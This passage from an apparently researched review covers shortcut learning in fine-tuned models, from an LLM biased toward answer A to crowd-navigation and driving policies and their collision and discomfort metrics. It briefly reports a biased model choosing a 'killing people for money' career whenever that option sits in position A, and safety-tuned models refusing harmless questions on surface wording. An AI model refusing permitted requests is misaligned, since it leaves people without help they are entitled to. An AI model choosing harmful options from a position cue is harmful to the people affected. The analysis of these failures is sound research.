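| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5% | 15.6% | 2.2% | 29.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.7% | 9.9% | 31.1% | 26.9% |

Qwen2.5 3B is the clearest case of a cue overriding a skill. The judge classed about two thirds of its answers as decoupled, meaning that the model worked out the question correctly but chose a wrong option. The numeric check found far fewer cases, but it misses working that reaches the right amount and then ends on another number. The judge seems to overcount decoupled answers from weak models, since it found them in 31% of the unbiased Gemma 3 1B's answers. The true rate is therefore uncertain, but both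 methods found a large increase in the same three models.

A model can have a low rate of decoupled answers because it seldom chooses a wrong option, as with Qwen2.5 14B, or because it often can't do the mathematics, as with the smallest models. The rate is therefore informative only alongside the model's accuracy and its share of A answers.

The biased Llama 3.1 8B may also have lost some skill. It answered 31% of the questions correctly, and the judge found correct working behind its wrong answers to another 29%. It therefore worked out at most about 60% of the questions, while its control answered 82% correctly, some of them perhaps by luck. Biased training didn't reward good working, so the working may have deteriorated. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, the same sum gives at most 69%, slightly above its control's accuracy of 67%, so there is no clear sign of a loss.

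Swapping the positions of the answers while keeping their content can also show whether a model is responding to position or content. The team asked the models to choose between a career killing people for money and one doing honest work. The biased Qwen2.5 1.5B chose the harmful option in 84% of 50 attempts when it was option A and never when it was option B. Before training, the rates were 4% and 0%, so the model had learnt to prefer a position rather than harm. However, the test used only one question, and most of the larger models hardly ever chose the harmful option.

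The third cause, a cue that comes from pretraining, is harder to find when the earlier model could not do the new task, because there is no earlier score to compare with. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) instead compared models with different pretraining. They trained one network to recognise gender in photographs of celebrities and three others to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces. They then fine-tuned each on 1,024 photographs to recognise another attribute, such as earrings, and measured how much the false positive rate differed between women and men.

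The network that had learnt gender ended up more biased than the others for four of eleven attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes). For the other seven, it was no more biased. The starting point mattered more when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender and harder to see than gender. It also mattered more with few fine-tuning images. The difference between starting points disappeared with about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes. If two starting models end up with different biases after the same fine-tuning, the fine-tuning data cannot be the only cause.

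### Other cues and training methods

Real fine-tuning data are seldom as one-sided as the mathematics questions. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared datasets in which 10% or 90% of the examples followed a spurious pattern. They used three Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters and three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce good answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer, and Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) learns from answers marked as good or bad. The table gives the average accuracy of the three models with 10% and then 90% biased data:

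| Task | Pattern in the biased examples | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a document | The preferred response is "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |
| Questions about a document | The answer is late in the text | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
| Questions about a document | Correct answers contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
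| Mathematics | Correct answers contain certain common words | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Mathematics | All answers are between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |

Several rows show reassuring accuracies, but some of these tests could hardly have revealed a shortcut. A model that has learnt to put a date or the word "the" in every answer can still be right, while one that has learnt to reply "no answer" will be wrong whenever the document contains an answer. The two large drops occurred where following the pattern leads to wrong answers. To measure reliance on the harmless-looking patterns, a tester would have to count how often the models add a date that nobody asked for.

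SFT scored ten points higher with 90% biased data, although restricting the answers to small numbers should also have caused errors. One training problem ended by dividing the result by 20, which brought it into the range, and the worked solution still showed all the arithmetic. Such examples give a model practice in the intended skill even when the range of answers is narrow.

The differences between methods in the table are hard to interpret. SFT used a learning rate four to seven times higher than the other two methods and made three passes over the data instead of one, so its larger changes may come from more intensive training. The experiment also has no untuned model as a baseline, so SFT's lower mathematics scores could mean that SFT damaged the models or that the other methods improved them. The change from 10% to 90% does measure the effect of more bias, but on broader test data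 rather than data with the bias reversed.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) fine-tuned language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to rate restaurant reviews. The 2,019 training reviews were either positive and mentioned the ambience or negative and did not mention it. Africa and Mani then tested the models on 4,279 reviews that broke this pattern and counted how often the ratings still matched the ambience cue. If ratings count only as positive or negative, random guessing would match the cue about half the time, so only a rate well above one half would indicate a shortcut rather than a general loss of skill. They excluded runs in which fine-tuning failed to produce the shortcut, because they wanted to study what happened to it afterwards. Their results therefore don't show how often fine-tuning fails to produce it.

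Fine-tuning for safety can install a similar shortcut. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Mirage* that after such training, models that process images and text refused questions based more on surface wording than on harm, and they refused some harmless questions too.

### Removing the shortcut afterwards

If a model still has the skill, further training on unbiased data should restore it fairly quickly. Mishra and colleagues trained their biased models for another 200 steps on the shuffled questions. On the mathematics test, the judge's decoupling rate for Qwen2.5 3B fell from 65.9% to 0.7%, an almost complete recovery by this measure. For Qwen2.5 1.5B it fell only from 42.7% to 25.4%, and the runs varied widely.

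The preference for A also persisted on other kinds of question. The team gave the models 50 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, on subjects such as biology and formal logic. Biased versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B chose A 72% to 80% of the time, compared with 24% to 32% for the controls. After the additional training, models from two of the three runs still chose A about 84% of the time. The same model still picked the harmful career in 70% of attempts when it was option A. Fifty questions give only a rough estimate, but the gap is too large to be sampling error. A developer who repairs a model should therefore test it on other tasks too, because the shortcut can remain despite a good score on the repaired task.

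Training a model on its own answers is unlikely to help. Africa and Mani took models that had learnt the ambience shortcut and applied *consistency training*, a group of methods that make a model's answers agree across different samples or versions of a question. The shortcut became weaker in half of 173 runs. This result is not surprising if the reviews for the second stage had the same bias as those for the first, because training a model on its own ratings of aligned reviews does nothing to discourage the shortcut.

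Changing the fine-tuning data works better, and it doesn't always take a large change. Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned MoCo, a network pretrained on unlabelled photographs, to recognise bags under the eyes. In the test data, women made up 20% of the people with this attribute. The team varied that share in the 1,024 fine-tuning images, either by choosing different images or by giving existing ones more weight:

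| Women among people with the attribute | AUROC, different images | Gap in false positives, different images | AUROC, reweighted | Gap in false positives, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | 46 points | 0.892 | 45 points |
| 30% | 0.88 | 27 points | 0.886 | 34 points |
| 40% | 0.85 | 5 points | 0.86 | 17 points |

The gap is the false positive rate for men minus the rate for women. When the team used different images to raise the share of women from 20% to 40%, the gap almost disappeared, but AUROC fell by 0.03. Because the test data still had the original bias, a developer who looked only at AUROC would have preferred 20% or 30%. Reweighting needs no new photographs, but it was less effective.

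Cohen-Wang and colleagues replaced the biased data with a very small unbiased set. The task was to recognise blond hair in the celebrity photographs, where 24% of women but only 2% of men are blond. They used an image generator to make copies of photographs of women with the opposite hair colour, keeping only the changes inside the hair region. The blond and non-blond images therefore matched in age, hairstyle and everything else. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with captions, on 64 of these images, half originals and half edited copies.

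CLIP fine-tuned on the full, biased collection was hardly more robust than networks trained from scratch. When fine-tuned on the 64 edited images, it had high average accuracy and much better worst-group accuracy than the trend for networks trained from scratch would predict. It also worked on men, although the 64 images showed only women. Networks trained from scratch needed many more edited images to reach comparable accuracy. Pretraining evidently helped the model handle something new, as the rule of thumb predicts, while the edited pairs removed the bias. An unedited set with equal numbers of blond and non-blond women worked almost as well.

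A developer with only 64 images could not repeat the whole procedure, because the team chose the learning rate by training on 32 different sets of that size, drawn from a pool of 16,000 images. The small set also meant that the model received only 16 updates, one per pass over the data, so it stayed closer to the original CLIP, which had never seen the biased collection. Some of the robustness may come from this short training rather than from the edited pairs. Fine-tuning CLIP for the same 16 updates on 64 ordinary, biased photographs would separate the two effects.

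## What collision and discomfort rates reveal about a policy

A *policy* is a model that chooses actions, such as how a robot should move through a crowd or how a car should steer. Policies can learn shortcuts like other models, but their mistakes are harder to count because there is usually more than one acceptable route through a crowd. In *open-loop evaluation*, developers compare a policy's outputs with what a person or vehicle did in a recording. In *closed-loop evaluation*, they let the policy act, usually in a simulator, and observe what happens.

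### Why distance from a recorded path is a poor measure

Open-loop tests often report the average distance between predicted and recorded positions. Suppose a recorded path leaves a gap of 40 cm between the robot and a bystander. A predicted path shifted 50 cm away from the bystander has the same 50 cm error as one shifted 50 cm toward the bystander, but the second path causes a collision.

In *Social NCE*, Liu, Yan and Alahi (2020) measured errors and collisions separately for models that predict where pedestrians will walk over the next 4.8 seconds. The error was the distance between the predicted and actual end points. The collision rate was the share of test cases in which the predicted paths of different people collided. They trained each model in the usual way, then again with the extra task of telling a person's real future position from made-up positions right beside other people.

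| Model and test cases | End-point error, usual → extra task | Collision rate, usual → extra task |
|---|---|---|
| Social-LSTM, people walking in groups | 0.97 m → 0.97 m | 7.44% → 4.65% |
| Directional-LSTM, people avoiding each other | 1.33 m → 1.33 m | 12.92% → 10.42% |
| Social-STGCNN, average of five datasets | 0.765 m → 0.756 m | 4.70% → 2.96% |
| Trajectron++, average of five datasets | 0.403 m → 0.398 m | 1.37% → 0.93% |

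The errors hardly changed, but collisions fell by a fifth to two fifths. The paper reports a 45.7% reduction for Trajectron++, but that is the mean of five percentage reductions, and the average rate fell by about a third. Liu and colleagues suspect that the extra task changes the paths locally but not their overall course. Someone who compared only the errors would have had no reason to prefer the safer models.

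Small errors can also build up once a policy acts for itself. The same team trained a policy to imitate 5,000 simulated runs in which an expert policy steered a robot past five pedestrians. The expert almost never came close to anyone, so the imitator had few examples of how to move away after getting too close. In closed-loop tests, it came within half a metre of people more often than the expert had, and it collided in 11.1% of runs. When trained on only 2,000 demonstrations, it collided in 29%. The extra task cut the collision rate from 11.1% to 3.4%, and the time to reach the goal stayed at 10.3 seconds. An open-loop test on the expert's own runs would have included hardly any of the situations in which the imitator failed.

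### Counting collisions

The *collision rate* is the share of test runs in which the robot or vehicle hits something. For collisions with people, a tester can compute it as

collision rate = (number of runs in which the smallest distance *d* falls below *c*) / (number of runs),

where *d* is the distance in metres to the nearest person and *c* is the distance that counts as contact. The choice of *c* matters a great deal. In the simulator that Liu and colleagues used, a collision means that the gap between the robot's edge and a person's edge falls below zero, which happens when their centres are about 0.6 m apart. Sun, Baldini and colleagues (2021), in *Move Beyond Trajectories*, set the limit at 0.21 m, because that was the closest any two people came to each other in the recorded crowd they used for testing. If they measured between the tracked centres of people, as seems likely, a robot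 that passed at 0.5 m would have collided in the first study and would not even have caused discomfort in the second.

Studies also differ in which objects a robot can hit. Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues (2026), in *TASC*, end a run when the centres of robot and pedestrian are less than 0.65 m apart, and count a separate wall collision when the robot's centre comes within 0.55 m of a wall. Some benchmarks count a run as successful even if the robot hits something. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026), which tests robots that follow written directions through simulated buildings, therefore adds a "clean" success rate for runs without a collision at any step. It also found that the robots' own outputs predicted collisions poorly, with an AUROC of 0.30 to 0.67, where guessing would give 0.5.

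The number of collisions can give a different impression from the share of runs with a collision. Pohland, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Stranger Danger! Identifying and Avoiding Unpredictable Pedestrians in RL-based Social Robot Navigation*, report that their changes to a policy called SARL cut collisions by 82%, from 153 to 28 over 100 runs. The share of runs with at least one collision fell by 58%, from 26% to 11%. The original policy averaged about six collisions per run among the runs that had any.

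### Coming too close

*Discomfort* has two meanings in this research. For people near a robot, it means that the robot comes too close. Liu and colleagues drew the line at a gap of 0.2 m, and the score for each time step in their simulator was

- −0.25 if *d* < 0 (a collision)
- −0.1 + *d*/2 if 0 ≤ *d* < 0.2 (discomfort)
- 1 if the robot reaches its goal
- 0 otherwise

where *d* is the gap in metres. The penalty for discomfort therefore shrinks from 0.1 at the point of contact to nothing at 0.2 m. Sun and colleagues used a distance of 0.3 m, which people in their recording had broken only three times, and reported the share of runs in which the robot came closer than that.

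Other studies count time instead of runs. Wang, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics for Evaluating Social Conformity of Crowd Navigation Algorithms*, define

personal-space measure = (time steps in which the nearest person is closer than *ε*) / (all time steps).

They suggest 1.2 m for *ε* but used 0.2 m in their tests. Zhou and Garcke (2024), in *Learning Crowd Behaviors in Navigation with Attention-based Spatial-Temporal Graphs*, also report a share of time. If a robot crowds someone for one second of every 20-second run, its discomfort rate is 100% as a share of runs but 5% as a share of time. Even when a paper states its formula, the figures in its tables may not match it. Wang and colleagues also define a related measure, for crossing paths, as a share of time, but its published averages lie between 2.45 and 3.54. No share can exceed 1, so these figures are probably seconds.

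### Braking, swerving and jerk

For passengers, discomfort means harsh motion. Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort by Construction*, measured it in simulated cars from four quantities, updated every Δ*t* = 0.1 seconds:

- forward acceleration, in m/s²: (new speed − old speed) / Δ*t*
- sideways acceleration, in m/s²: speed × turning rate, with the turning rate in radians per second
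- forward and sideways jerk, in m/s³: (new acceleration − old acceleration) / Δ*t*

A car that goes from coasting to an acceleration of 2 m/s² within one step has a jerk of 20 m/s³. For each quantity, the discomfort rate is the fraction of driven steps in which it falls outside a permitted range. Steps after a car reaches its goal don't count, because otherwise a policy could lower its rate by finishing early. The two sets of limits come from earlier research. The "normal" limits reflect what seated passengers tolerate, and the "aggressive" limits reflect the extremes of human driving.

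The policies were trained on 80,000 traffic scenes and tested on 10,000 held-out scenes from the same collection. Some could choose any acceleration and steering rate on a fixed grid, while others could choose only actions that kept the car within the limits.

| Limits on the car's motion | Reached the goal | Collided | Steps outside the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.74% | 0.48% | Far more than 25% (aggressive limits) |
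| Aggressive | 96.89% | 1.65% | Almost none |
| Normal | 92.73% | 2.27% | Almost none |

The unrestricted policy has the lowest collision rate of the three. But it avoided some collisions by last-second braking and swerving that no passenger would accept, so Rothenhäusler and colleagues argue that its low collision rate reflects the simulator more than the policy. A harsh swerve is sometimes the right choice, and forbidding it has a drawback, as the second column of percentages shows. Still, the policy exceeds the limits of aggressive human driving in over a quarter of its steps, which is too often for these moves to be only emergency responses.

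A report of discomfort should say which kind it measured, because a robot can do well on one kind and badly on another. Wang and colleagues also measured the average squared jerk of four crowd-navigation policies. CADRL was the smoothest, at 5.63 (m/s³)², and GA3C-CADRL was the roughest, at 10.88 (m/s³)². But GA3C-CADRL did better on the personal-space measure, with 0.15 against CADRL's 0.40.

### An invented robot that expects people on its left

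In an invented example, developers fine-tune a delivery robot in corridors where people pass on its left in 95% of runs. The robot is supposed to respond to where each person is heading, but it relies on the usual side instead and learns to move right whenever somebody approaches. This works when the person passes on the left, but it takes the robot into the person's path when they pass on the right.

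Say that the robot hits someone in 1% of aligned runs and 15% of conflicting ones, and comes too close in 4% and 40%, with collisions included. Before fine-tuning, the rates were 1% and 4% on either side. Weighting the runs in the same way as for accuracy gives 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 15% = 1.7% for collisions on the matched set, and the other rates follow likewise:

| Policy | Collisions, matched | Collisions, reversed | Discomfort, matched | Discomfort, reversed |
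|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.0% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| After fine-tuning | 1.7% | 14.3% | 5.8% | 38.2% |

The developers could easily miss the increase in collisions on the matched set. A test of 500 runs is realistic. *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026), for example, tests a fine-tuned policy on 500 runs with random seeds that training did not use, so the situations are new but come from the same simulator. In 500 matched runs, the original delivery robot would hit someone in about 5 and the fine-tuned one in 8 or 9. The difference of 0.7 percentage points has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so chance alone could easily produce it. In about one in five such comparisons, the fine-tuned robot would have no more collisions than the original.

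Discomfort gives an earlier warning than collisions because it is more common. The original robot would come too close in about 20 of the 500 runs and the fine-tuned one in about 29. This difference of 1.8 percentage points is still not conclusive, since its standard error is 1.4, but the fine-tuned robot would look worse in about nine comparisons in ten. The developers would need about 2,200 matched runs of each policy for the expected difference in collisions to reach two standard errors, and about 1,150 for the expected difference in discomfort.

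Fifty runs on the reversed set would be enough to expose the shortcut. The fine-tuned robot would have about 7 collisions and come too close in 19 runs. The original would come too close in 2 runs and, in most such tests, have at most one collision. Developers who suspected the cue could also sort their 500 matched runs by side. The fine-tuned robot would come too close in about 10 of the roughly 25 conflicting runs, compared with 1 for the original.

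Real matched tests can make policies just as hard to tell apart. In *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026), two learned policies collide in 2.24% and 2.72% of runs under training conditions. The paper describes that task as nearly saturated and adds three tests with different crowd flows or dynamics.

The ratio of discomfort to collisions depends on whether they are counted by time step or by run. The main simulation in *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) produced no collisions, so the study added a second, in which a quarter of the runs had weaker avoidance, more obstacles and higher speeds. In that simulation, near-misses made up 3.93% of time steps and collisions 0.06%, a ratio of about 65 to 1. But a collision ends the run, so it takes up only one time step, while a near-miss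 can last for many. Collisions ended 108 of the 600 runs, or 18%.

Anyone building a reversed-bias test should define a person's side by where that person starts and is heading, because a robot that always moves right will itself cause more people to pass on its left. The matched and reversed runs also need equally large crowds. In Malmir and colleagues' simulator, the rate of collisions with people rose from 4.5% with five pedestrians to 17.4% with ten, even though no cue had changed.

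A robot's preference for one side becomes a harmful shortcut only if the robot follows it when somebody is in the way. When Wang and colleagues had single pedestrians walk towards the robot, CADRL kept to the right in 95% of cases and never failed. They count keeping to a consistent side as good manners, since people in many places do the same.

### Policies that rely on people making way

If simulated people always step aside for the robot, a policy can learn the shortcut of driving ahead and relying on them to avoid it. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025) trained policies in two versions of a simulator, one in which people reacted to the robot and one in which they behaved as if it were invisible. It then tested three policies of each kind in both versions, running each policy 1,250 times per version.

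Policies trained with people who reacted to the robot had few collisions when tested with such people, but nearly half of their runs ended in a collision when people ignored the robot. Policies trained with people who ignored the robot had few collisions in both settings, and fewer than the other group even when people reacted. Both kinds of policy therefore had low collision rates in the setting they were trained in, and only the changed setting showed that the first kind depended on other people's caution.

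This was only a partial reversal, because the people ignored the robot instead of seeking it out, and the policies were new rather than fine-tuned. But the change is realistic, and the study mentions pedestrians who look at their phones as an example.

Sun and colleagues made a similar change using recordings of pedestrians. In each of 181 runs, they removed one pedestrian from the recording, gave the robot that pedestrian's start and destination, and let it find a way through the others. The pedestrian had already walked one route, so at least one safe route existed. They counted a run as "freezing" if the robot's path was more than 1.25 times as long as the pedestrian's.

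| Who moved through the crowd | Discomfort | Collisions | Freezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The removed pedestrian | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |
| DistNav, the team's own planner | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| CADRL | 12% | 6.6% | 80% |
| SARL | 50% | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| ORCA | 63% | 48.6% | 58% |

ORCA is a hand-written rule that assumes two parties on a collision course will each do half of the avoiding. It beat every other method in the study in a simulator where everybody follows that rule, but the people in the recorded crowd did not move to avoid the robot. ORCA's designers chose the assumption, so it is not a learnt shortcut in ORCA. SARL and CADRL, however, had trained among simulated people who follow the same rule, so they could have learnt to rely on it. The recorded crowd is also a harsher test than a real crowd, because real people would have dodged some of these robots.

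Pohland and colleagues observe that most earlier studies tested policies with the same model of pedestrian behaviour used in training, so those tests were matched. SARL's original paper reported no collisions among five people. When Pohland and colleagues tested SARL in crowds of up to twenty people that mixed three kinds of behaviour, it collided in 26% of runs and spent 17.0% of its time in people's personal space. Some of the increase in collisions must come from the larger crowds. In a separate experiment, they kept the ORCA rule and added random movements. SARL and its modified versions did about equally well when the deviations were small, and differed clearly only when the movements became much less predictable.

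### What the two rates leave out

A robot that never moves can have collision and discomfort rates of 0%. Malmir and colleagues came across this by accident when six of eight policies they had retrained stood still with nobody else in the room, although all eight moved normally around people. Those six would score 0% on both rates there without ever reaching their goal.

Excessive caution is a more common version of the problem. When Pohland and colleagues trained SARL with no penalty for closeness, it often hit people. When they penalised it for coming closer than a set distance, and that distance was more than 0.1 m, it often ran out of time. CADRL took a long detour in 80% of runs in the recorded crowd, so its 6.6% collision rate there makes it look better than it was.

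Stopping does not guarantee safety. Malmir and colleagues added a rule that halted their robot whenever a collision seemed less than two seconds away. With ten pedestrians, collisions with people rose from 17.4% to 30.9% and time-outs from 0.4% to 14.0%, because the simulated people walked into the stationary robot. The team thinks a brief stop would be the safer failure among real people. Without the rule, the pedestrian was approaching faster than the robot in 78% of the collisions. A collision rate alone does not distinguish these cases from ones in which the robot drives into a bystander.

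The type of obstacle can reverse a comparison. The same team trained one policy with exactly seven pedestrians in every run and another with anywhere from zero to ten, then tested both in 10,000 runs per crowd size:

| Pedestrians in the test | Training crowd | Success | Hit a person | Hit a wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Always 7 | 89.3% | 3.5% | 6.0% |
| 5 | 0 to 10 | 93.4% | 4.5% | 1.9% |
| 7 | Always 7 | 86.2% | 7.2% | 5.1% |
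| 7 | 0 to 10 | 89.2% | 8.6% | 2.2% |
| 10 | Always 7 | 79.1% | 15.4% | 3.6% |
| 10 | 0 to 10 | 78.8% | 17.4% | 3.6% |

The policy that always trained with seven people hit fewer people at every crowd size. But with five pedestrians, it hit something in 9.5% of runs, compared with 6.4% for the other policy, because it ran into walls three times as often. It also timed out in 1.3% to 2.0% of runs, compared with 0.3% to 0.4% for the other policy. It reached its goal less often in the two smaller crowds, yet a tester who counted only collisions with people would have picked it. The team trained this fixed-crowd policy only once, so another training run might give a different pattern.

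Time-outs accounted for much of the difference in Wang and colleagues' tests across four scenarios, in which people crossed a circle, walked at random, or moved in streams parallel or perpendicular to the robot's path. The published CADRL had been trained only with random movement.

| CADRL | Success | Collisions | Time-outs |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 86.10% | 8.35% | 5.55% |
| Retrained on all four scenarios | 93.50% | 5.05% | 1.45% |

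The success rate rose by 7.4 points, 4.1 from fewer time-outs and 3.3 from fewer collisions. Random movement could produce all of these scenarios, but the team suspects that orderly streams of people hardly ever arose by chance, which would make them a rare group that an average hides. The retrained version was trained on all four scenarios, so its score of 93.5% also comes from test conditions that match its training.

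A fall in collisions is also easier to interpret alongside the success rate. *Attribute-Aware Crowd Generation* (2026) trained four navigation policies on a new kind of simulated crowd, and the collision rate fell for all of them. In one test, RGL's collision rate fell from 5.1% to 2.1% while its success rate rose from 93.8% to 96.6%, a clear improvement. For CrowdNav++, the success rate fell too, so more runs must have ended with the robot neither hitting anyone nor reaching its goal.

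Discomfort figures also depend on which runs they include. Wang and colleagues computed theirs from successful runs only. This excludes runs in which a policy crowds people and then hits them, so a rise in collisions could make the policy appear to cause less discomfort. Counting every run up to the moment it ends avoids this.

*Robot Navigation in Constrained Pedestrian Environments using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives fuller results, with separate rates for success, time-outs, collisions with pedestrians and collisions with obstacles, plus a measure in centimetres of how far the robot intrudes on personal space. *A short methodological review on social robot navigation benchmarking* (Chhetri, Torrejón and colleagues, 2025) found that only 46 of the 85 papers it covered reported any social measure, such as distance to people.

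A reversed-bias test also needs the full set of outcome rates. Suppose the hypothetical delivery robot had instead learnt to stop whenever someone approached on its right and wait until its time ran out. Its collision and discomfort rates could stay at 1% and 4% on both the matched and reversed sets. But if it timed out in 60% of conflicting runs and in no aligned ones, its time-out rate would rise from 3% on the matched set to 57% on the reversed one.

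## Driving and robot policies whose good scores rested on shortcuts

Real driving and robot policies have learnt rules like that of the invented delivery robot, which expected people on its left. Many of these policies learn by *imitation*, which means they are trained to predict what an expert did from what the expert saw at each moment of a recording. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the danger with two policies that learn to drive from the same recordings. The first sees the road and the dashboard, including a light that comes on when the driver brakes, and it learns to brake when the light is on. The second sees the same pictures with the dashboard masked. Both policies fit the recordings, but only the second drives well. The paper uses the terms *causal confusion* and *causal misidentification* for this mistake, in which a policy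 treats something that accompanies the expert's action as the reason for it.

### A brake light and a better validation score

Suppose a camera records ten frames a second for a minute, and the driver brakes twice, for three seconds each time. The light shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. A policy that copies the light is wrong only in the first frame of each braking manoeuvre and the first frame after it, or four frames out of 600. It would score 99.3% on more recordings of the same kind. On the road, though, it would never brake, because the light is off at the start and comes on only after the policy brakes.

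The first frame of braking is a conflicting example, because the brake light is still off when the right action is to brake. Such frames are rare in the recordings only because the expert's braking turns the light on a moment later. When the policy drives, the light stays off until the policy itself brakes, so every moment that calls for braking before then is a conflicting example. Letting a policy act can therefore reverse a cue even if nobody has built a reversed-bias test.

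The same paper reproduces results from an earlier study, in which two policies learned to drive in scenes from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Both had the same architecture and received the same overhead images, but one also received the car's recent positions.

| | Without past positions | With past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Validation perplexity (lower is better) | 0.989 | 0.834 |
| Distance | 268.95 | 144.92 |
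| Interventions | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 2.94 ± 1.79 |
| Collisions | 3.38 ± 2.55 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |

The extra information improved the validation measure by 16%, but the distance fell by almost half and the collisions nearly doubled. The published table has no units, but the collision figures are probably counts, since they exceed 1 and so can't be shares of runs. They vary so much that the difference in collisions alone would be weak evidence, but all three driving measures got worse. A developer who chose by validation score would therefore have picked the worse driver. The comparison removes a possible cue rather than reversing it, and it doesn't show which part of the car's history did the harm.

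De Haan and colleagues planted the cue themselves in five simulated tasks, including the video game Pong and a car that has to climb a hill. In one version of each task, the policy's input included its previous action, shown in the games as a small number in the corner of the screen. The other version left it out. All policies reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. When they acted, the policies given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or never did. In Pong, the policy with the extra number had the lower validation loss but scored fewer points.

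The team's solution was to choose a policy by how well it performed in the task. They trained one network to work with any subset of its inputs hidden, tried different subsets in the task, and used the total reward to work out which inputs to keep. A validation set that shared the training bias could not have guided this search. On the hill-climbing task and a simulated hopping robot, the method identified the right inputs in tens of trial runs.

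A policy's own actions can also cause failures that have nothing to do with cues. Small errors can lead it into situations that the recordings hardly contain, as with the robot that learned to imitate an expert among five pedestrians. This is a form of *covariate shift*, in which the inputs change but the right action for each input does not. It is an alternative explanation for many of the failures that researchers attribute to shortcuts.

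### A planted cue in pedestrian forecasting

Liu, Cadei and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robust and Adaptive Motion Forecasting*, came close to a reversed-bias test for predicted motion. Their model watched pedestrians for 3.2 seconds and predicted their paths over the next 4.8 seconds. To each recorded position, the team added a third number,

*σ* = *α*·(*γ* + 1),

where *γ* is the squared change in the person's velocity over the next eight time steps and *α* sets the strength of the cue. They presented *σ* as measurement noise. In real crowds, noise and curved paths do tend to occur together, because people block the sensor's view and walk around each other. Since *γ* looks eight steps ahead, *σ* also reveals something about the path that the model has to predict.

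The model was trained on recordings from four places, with *α* set to 1, 2, 4 and 8, and tested on a fifth place with values from 1 to 64. It predicted well within the training range, but at 64 its average error rose to 3.0, about three times its level within that range. Its predicted paths became much shorter, as if the walkers were about to slow down abruptly, although the recorded paths had not changed. A version trained with a penalty for using features that behave differently from place to place was far steadier and did about as well within the training range.

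The team strengthened the cue without reversing it, since *σ* still rises with curvature when *α* is 64. The cue does become misleading for people who walk straight ahead, because they now get a *σ* of 64. At the training place with *α* = 8, that value would have meant a *γ* of 7, which hardly anyone reaches. Someone who walks at 1.3 metres per second and turns right round has a *γ* of about 1.1, if the positions are in metres, so *σ* would seldom have exceeded 17 in training. At the highest setting, every value is far above that. The experiment establishes that the model used *σ*, because nothing else changed, but part of the error may come from the unfamiliar size of the number. A real reversal would keep *σ* between 1 and 17 and give the highest values to the straightest walkers.

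### Planners that hardly needed to see the traffic

*Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) recounts how planners have scored well on driving benchmarks for the wrong reasons. On nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, a planner without camera input got competitive scores from the car's speed, its past path and a navigation command, and a later one did so without cameras or the past path. Many of the drives were simple, so the car's current motion largely determined the next few seconds. A newer benchmark, NAVSIM, therefore leaves out the easiest scenes. Instead of measuring each plan's distance from the recorded path, it runs the plan in a four-second simulation and scores it for safety, progress and comfort. A small network that receives only the car's own motion and the navigation command scores 66.4 out of 100 on NAVSIM, while DrivoR, a leading planner with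 cameras, scores 93.7.

Löwens and colleagues then replaced DrivoR's camera input with memories of other drives. For each test scene, the planner retrieved up to ten earlier drives that had passed within 20 metres. These memories could include where the road went and perhaps where traffic usually builds up, but not who was on the road at that moment. The team fine-tuned the planner to use them and compared it with the original and with a version that had neither cameras nor memories.

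| Test | Cameras | Memories | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM, version 1 | 93.7 | 91.1 | 72.9 |
| NAVSIM, version 2 | 46.7 | 45.0 | 28.3 |
| RealEngine, open loop | 86.6 | 87.1 | 65.6 |
| RealEngine, closed loop | 88.2 | 72.3 | 55.1 |
| RealEngine, safety tests with added road users | 53.8 | 28.1 | 39.2 |
| Bench2Drive, success rate | 30.5% | 9.5% | 2.4% |

In most cases where the planner stopped at a red light it couldn't see, the recorded driver had already begun to brake, and the planner received the car's speed and acceleration at that moment. The memories also indicated a crossing ahead, so the planner kept braking until the four seconds were over. It also drove more cautiously than the original, which lowered its progress score from 90.0 to 86.0 but kept it safe.

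Neither trick works for long on Bench2Drive, where the car starts from a standstill and even the routes that the memory planner completed took 79 seconds on average. But long episodes alone are not enough to expose the planner. On HUGSIM, another closed-loop test, with episodes of up to 56 seconds, it scored 32.2, close to the 36.4 it scored with cameras, probably because most of the routes are straight and simple.

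In this study, the team trained a planner without the intended feature, the current traffic. The result shows that a planner can get a high NAVSIM score without reacting to other road users. The original DrivoR may still respond to traffic, as its much better results on Bench2Drive suggest. Its score in Pittsburgh rose from 39.0 to 42.7 after the team removed all Pittsburgh drives from its training data, so DrivoR had not simply memorised the test streets.

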